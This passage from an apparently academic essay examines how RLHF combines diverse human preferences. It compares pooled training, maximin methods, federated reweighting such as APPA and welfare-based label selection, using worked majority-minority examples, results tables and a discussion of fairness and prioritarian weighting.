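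Aouad and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, pooling weights each person's utilities by the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), so a unit of utility counts for less the more strongly a person feels. The variance is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks one answer 99% of the time.

The proposed remedy is to find the reward whose ranking of answers agrees with as many individual choices as possible. This gives the right ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. The utilities in the paper's own example are not, and the remedy fails there too, because 51% of the choices favour the wrong answer. It did better in a test with 43,834 pairs of answers and 200 simulated people, each based on an interview with a real person. The fitted reward disagreed with average utility on 8% of pairs, compared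 with 12% for pooled training, and the angle between the fitted and true directions of preference fell from 63° to 41°.

Harsanyi's theorem supports this target less than it may seem. The theorem uses utilities that describe choices between gambles, and Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that theirs describe sure outcomes. The difference between two of their utilities depends on how consistently someone chooses. A rater who picks A over B 73% of the time has a difference of 1, and one who does so 95% of the time has a difference of about 3. The second rater may care more, or may just be more careful. Averaging these numbers gives careful raters extra influence.

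### A majority and a minority

Suppose developers fit separate rewards for an 80% majority and a 20% minority. Answer A scores 9 for the majority and 1 for the minority, while answer B scores 5 and 4. The table converts each concave sum into its equally distributed equivalent so all the numbers are on the same scale.

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people | 7.4 | 4.8 | A |
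| Average over groups | 5 | 4.5 | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | B |
| Square root, over people | 6.8 | 4.8 | A |
| Square root, over groups | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| γ = 2, over people | 3.5 | 4.8 | B |

Pooled training also favours A, because 80% of raters prefer it. If we take the square root of the scores, the result depends on whether we count people or groups. Counting each group once gives each minority member four times the weight of a majority member, even before we give priority to low scores.

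### Raising the lowest group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose maximising the expected reward of the worst-off group. Their algorithm sorts raters into groups by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best fits their choices, then refitting the models. It then trains the language model on the reward of whichever group has the lowest expected reward. In one test, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The small model GPT-2, trained on the pooled reward, wrote very positive reviews regardless of length. They report that maximin training improved on existing methods, both for GPT-2 and for the larger Tulu2-7B.

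*MPO* (2025) connects the maximin rule to weighted sums. The lowest of several scores is the smallest weighted average of them, since we can put all the weight on the lowest. Maximin training is therefore like maximising a weighted sum while an opponent chooses the weights to minimise it.

A separate reward model needs enough data from its own group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that maximin training brought the minority close to parity only when it made up about 20% of the raters. Their alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's choices, and then learns how much each group values each trait. They compared the two methods on film reviews, where the majority wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted positive reviews, and on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step ones. The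 table shows the minority's average score:

| Minority share | Reviews: maximin | Reviews: shared traits | Maths: maximin | Maths: shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, maximin training reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. Sharing traits helped at every minority size in the reviews, but in the mathematics it helped only when the minority was 10% or less. One possible reason is that borrowing from the majority's data also makes the minority's reward more like the majority's, which is a disadvantage once the minority has enough data of its own.

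### Reweighting the groups

In *federated* training, each group keeps its data private, scores the model's answers itself, and sends only the scores to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared ways of combining these scores. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. A small Gemma model predicted how people would answer each survey question, and each country scored the prediction by how well it matched a separate model's estimate of that country's answers. An adaptive rule gave more weight to countries with low past scores.

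In one test, the model ranked the possible answers from most to least popular:

| Rule | Average score | Lowest country's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average, but plain averaging did best for the lowest-scoring country and training on the minimum did worst. These differences are small and may be noise. Srewa and colleagues also suggest that these surveys may be an easy case for agreement between groups.

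The minimum rule takes the lowest score on each prompt, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's scores over all prompts and then takes the lowest average. As with uncertain returns, averaging before or after taking the minimum can change which policy comes out best. The table measures success by the lowest average, which is what MaxMin-RLHF targets.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, develop the adaptive rule further. If h is a running average of a group's past scores, its weight α is proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1). A group with an average of 0.7 therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.8. The combined reward is

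ln(average over groups of e^(α × the group's score)),

or the plain average of the scores when they are already nearly equal.

This formula adapts a family of rules that Chanwoo Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, (1/α) × ln(average of e^(α × score)), with the same α for everyone. When α is negative, the rule is the equally distributed equivalent of a Kolm–Pollak function with β = −α, so it gives priority to raising low scores. APPA's weights are positive, which has the opposite effect. If two groups each have a weight of ½, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a combined reward of 0.270, but scores of 0.5 each give only 0.250. APPA's priority to the worse off therefore comes entirely from the weights based on past scores, and the formula's curvature slightly weakens it.

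Here are the results for predicting the share of people who would choose each answer in the international surveys, with the average score first and the lowest country's score second:

| Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |

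APPA did best on both measures for all three models. Its largest gain over the average rule was in a ranking test, where it raised the lowest country's score by 28%, from 0.359 to 0.461. But the original Gemma model scored 0.434, so much of that gain only made up for the drop under the average rule. In ranking tests with groups of Americans, Llama's lowest group did slightly better under the minimum rule, at 0.294 compared with 0.285.

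### Choosing whom to ask

Human judgements are expensive, so developers often use another model to predict people's preferences. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a welfare function to decide whose real preferences to collect. A person's level u is 1 minus the average squared error in the labels that represent their preferences. The objective is a weighted sum of (u + 0.5)^ρ / ρ, which is an Atkinson function of u + 0.5 with γ = 1 − ρ.

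In their main test, ρ is −5, so γ is 6. The same improvement counts about 2.7 times as much for someone at 0.6 as for someone at 0.8. Without the added 0.5, it would count about 5.6 times as much. The designer can also give a chosen group extra weight, but Ding and colleagues prove that if ρ is low enough, the best allocation is usually the maximin one, whatever those weights are.

With real labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method recovered 75–86% of the performance difference between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on real labels. The "people" in these training tests were synthetic, so the experiment shows that the method can find badly predicted preferences, but not that it helps any actual group.

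### Alignment as a choice among impacts

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat all such rules as ways of choosing from one set. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. For each question with two possible answers, they multiply the difference between the answers' features by p − ½, where p is the model's probability of choosing the first answer. The average over all questions is the model's *impact*, a list with one number per feature. Each person's gain over a model that answers at random is the sum of these numbers, weighted as in that person's utility.

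The set of possible impacts is convex, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Maximising average utility means finding the point in the set that is furthest in the direction of people's average preference. In the example of the majority and the minority, the impact depends only on the probability p of answer A. The majority gains 4(p − ½) and the minority gains −3(p − ½):

| Rule | p | Majority's gain | Minority's gain |
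|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Pooled training | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Highest average with no loss above 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Highest minimum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The second row illustrates one of their theorems. If the questions in training are like those in use, pooled training has the same effect as picking a rater at random for each question and copying their choice. When raters always pick the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying to such a model. This is compatible with Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning, because raters can gain by lying when developers use the reward to find the best of many answers.

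A limit on losses works like extra weight for the people it protects. For example, the minority's weight has to rise from 0.2 to about 1.07 to make p = ½ optimal. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied such limits to the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Both the highest-average rule and pooled training left some of them worse off than random answers would have. Stricter limits removed the losses but lowered the average gain, mainly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

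### Are the worst served the worst off?

Achieving the highest minimum score now requires a coin toss between A and B, although B had a higher minimum than A in the earlier table. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the earlier scores were levels, while these are gains over random answers, which sets a different zero point for each group.

We cannot determine the right zero point for each group's rewards from comparisons between answers. If we add 5 to all the minority's rewards, every predicted choice stays the same, but A then scores 9 for the majority and 6 for the minority, while B scores 5 and 9, so A now has the higher minimum instead of B. The average over people still favours A by 2.6. An additive target therefore needs only differences in reward that we can compare between people, while any rule that gives priority to people at low levels also needs comparable levels. Developers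 can rescale every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but this assumes that each group's best answer is equally good for it.

Even with a common scale, the lowest group may not be badly off. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their model, the lowest-reward group is the one with the least sharp preferences, whose own ideal model would spread its answers most widely. If that is right, maximin training may favour people who care little which answer they get. (The result depends on the scale, because adding a constant to a group's rewards leaves its preferences equally sharp.)

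In the federated tests, a score measures only how well the model predicts a group's opinions. The American groups include people who earn more than $100,000 a year, and men scored lowest of the eight groups that Srewa and colleagues plotted for APPA's Gemma model. A rule that raises the lowest score would give priority to a rich group if the model predicted that group's opinions worst.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a case in which the badly served group is worse off. A chatbot gives advice on applying to college, and most of its users are from high-income families. These users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so pooled training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose that the information lowers each high-income student's well-being by 0.1 units and raises each low-income student's by 5, and that 80% of users are high-income and the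 rest low-income. Providing it then raises average well-being by 0.92 units, so pooled training gives the wrong result here even by a plain sum of well-being, with no extra weight for the worse off.

A prioritarian would give more weight to the low-income students' gains because those students are worse off. But the developers can't tell from the raters' choices how well off the students are or how large the gains would be, so they would have to learn about the students' lives in some other way.

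Someone could still defend raising the lowest reward by arguing that all users have an equal claim to a chatbot that works for them. Fairness in Broome's sense would then require raising it, and a rich user whom the chatbot serves badly would have the same claim as a poor one.
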